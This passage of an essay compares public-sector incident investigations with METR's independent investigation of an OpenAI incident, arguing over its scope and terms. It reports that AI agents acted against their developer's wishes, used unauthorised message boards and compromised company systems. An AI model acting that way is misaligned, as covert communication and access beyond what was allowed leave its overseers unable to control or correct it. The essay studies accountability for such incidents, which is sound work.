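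There had been warning signs about the force's records. Joyce (2026) found in *Internal Audit Annual Report 2025/26* that poor record keeping was a common cause of the weaknesses that the force's internal auditors identified. The auditors' main themes had changed little since the previous year. Joyce nevertheless gave the force "reasonable assurance" overall, the second-highest of four ratings. The rating covered finance, risk management and much else, and may well have been fair. But a board member who read only the rating would not have learned that the force might be unable to reconstruct an important decision.

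Guildford could only repeat what colleagues had told him. The committee could also have asked for the search result itself and interviewed the person who obtained it, which might have settled the matter in December. The inspectors interviewed 20 people and reviewed about 200 documents, far less material than METR's, but they heard from somebody who knew what had happened.

The Home Secretary told MPs on 14 January that the case showed the need for a legal duty of candour on public officials, according to Parallel Parliament's *West Midlands Police Debate* (2026). Such a duty would give staff who know about an error a stronger reason to speak up before their chief gives evidence. On the committee's findings, it would not have changed what Guildford said, because he believed it. The duty would work best together with a rule on recording the use of AI, since officials can be candid only about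 what they know.

### Who should investigate, and on whose terms

Wijk and colleagues want independent investigation to become an established response when AI agents act against their developers' wishes. METR had published a general plan for such investigations the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues argue that outsiders should get involved while the company is still working out what happened, and they think OpenAI has set a strong precedent by allowing this.

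The main criticism of the precedent is that OpenAI's terms were too narrow. METR had planned to examine three topics that the agreement left out: whether the behaviour was part of a pattern, whether the agents would have gone further, and how the behaviour arose in training. Leaving out training may matter most for preventing another incident, if Apollo Research is right that the problem arose early in development. The dates were also restrictive. OpenAI has said its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise its systems after 13 July, but the investigators could not examine either period.

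A narrow scope is defensible because three people could not have answered every question in six days, and they published a useful account about six weeks after the attack, while memories were fresh. Lack of time is a weaker reason for excluding OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI published a separate report on the incident, which the investigators neither saw beforehand nor had permission to confirm. The independent report is therefore not confirmation of the company's claims, though a reader could easily assume it is.

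METR's reliance on companies' goodwill affected this investigation too. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly out of concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. Accident investigators should not have to consider whether a frank report will make companies less willing to invite them in.

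The West Midlands case shows what investigators can do with legal powers. IOPC used its "power of initiative" to take up the case without waiting for the force to refer it, and has examined more than 600 pieces of evidence. IOPC, the inspectorate and the committee could all publish their findings without the force's permission, and could also look beyond the original incident. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) reports that by September the inspectorate had completed a wider inspection of police contributions to safety advisory groups and called for a government review of public safety at events.

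Even with these powers, seven months into its investigation the IOPC had got only as far as telling five people that it was examining their conduct. Investigations that could end someone's career need safeguards that take time, and Cooke stresses that the inspectorate's review was not that kind of investigation. There is a good case for dividing the work the same way after AI incidents. Within weeks, a technical team could publish an account of what happened and why, and leave a slower body to decide whether any individual was to blame.

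The benefits agency's access clause already lets the auditor set the scope of an audit. The agency could also require the supplier to preserve the model and its logs from the first report of serious harm, and to let investigators examine the supplier's own account of what went wrong. This would settle the terms for incidents before either side knows what an incident would reveal.
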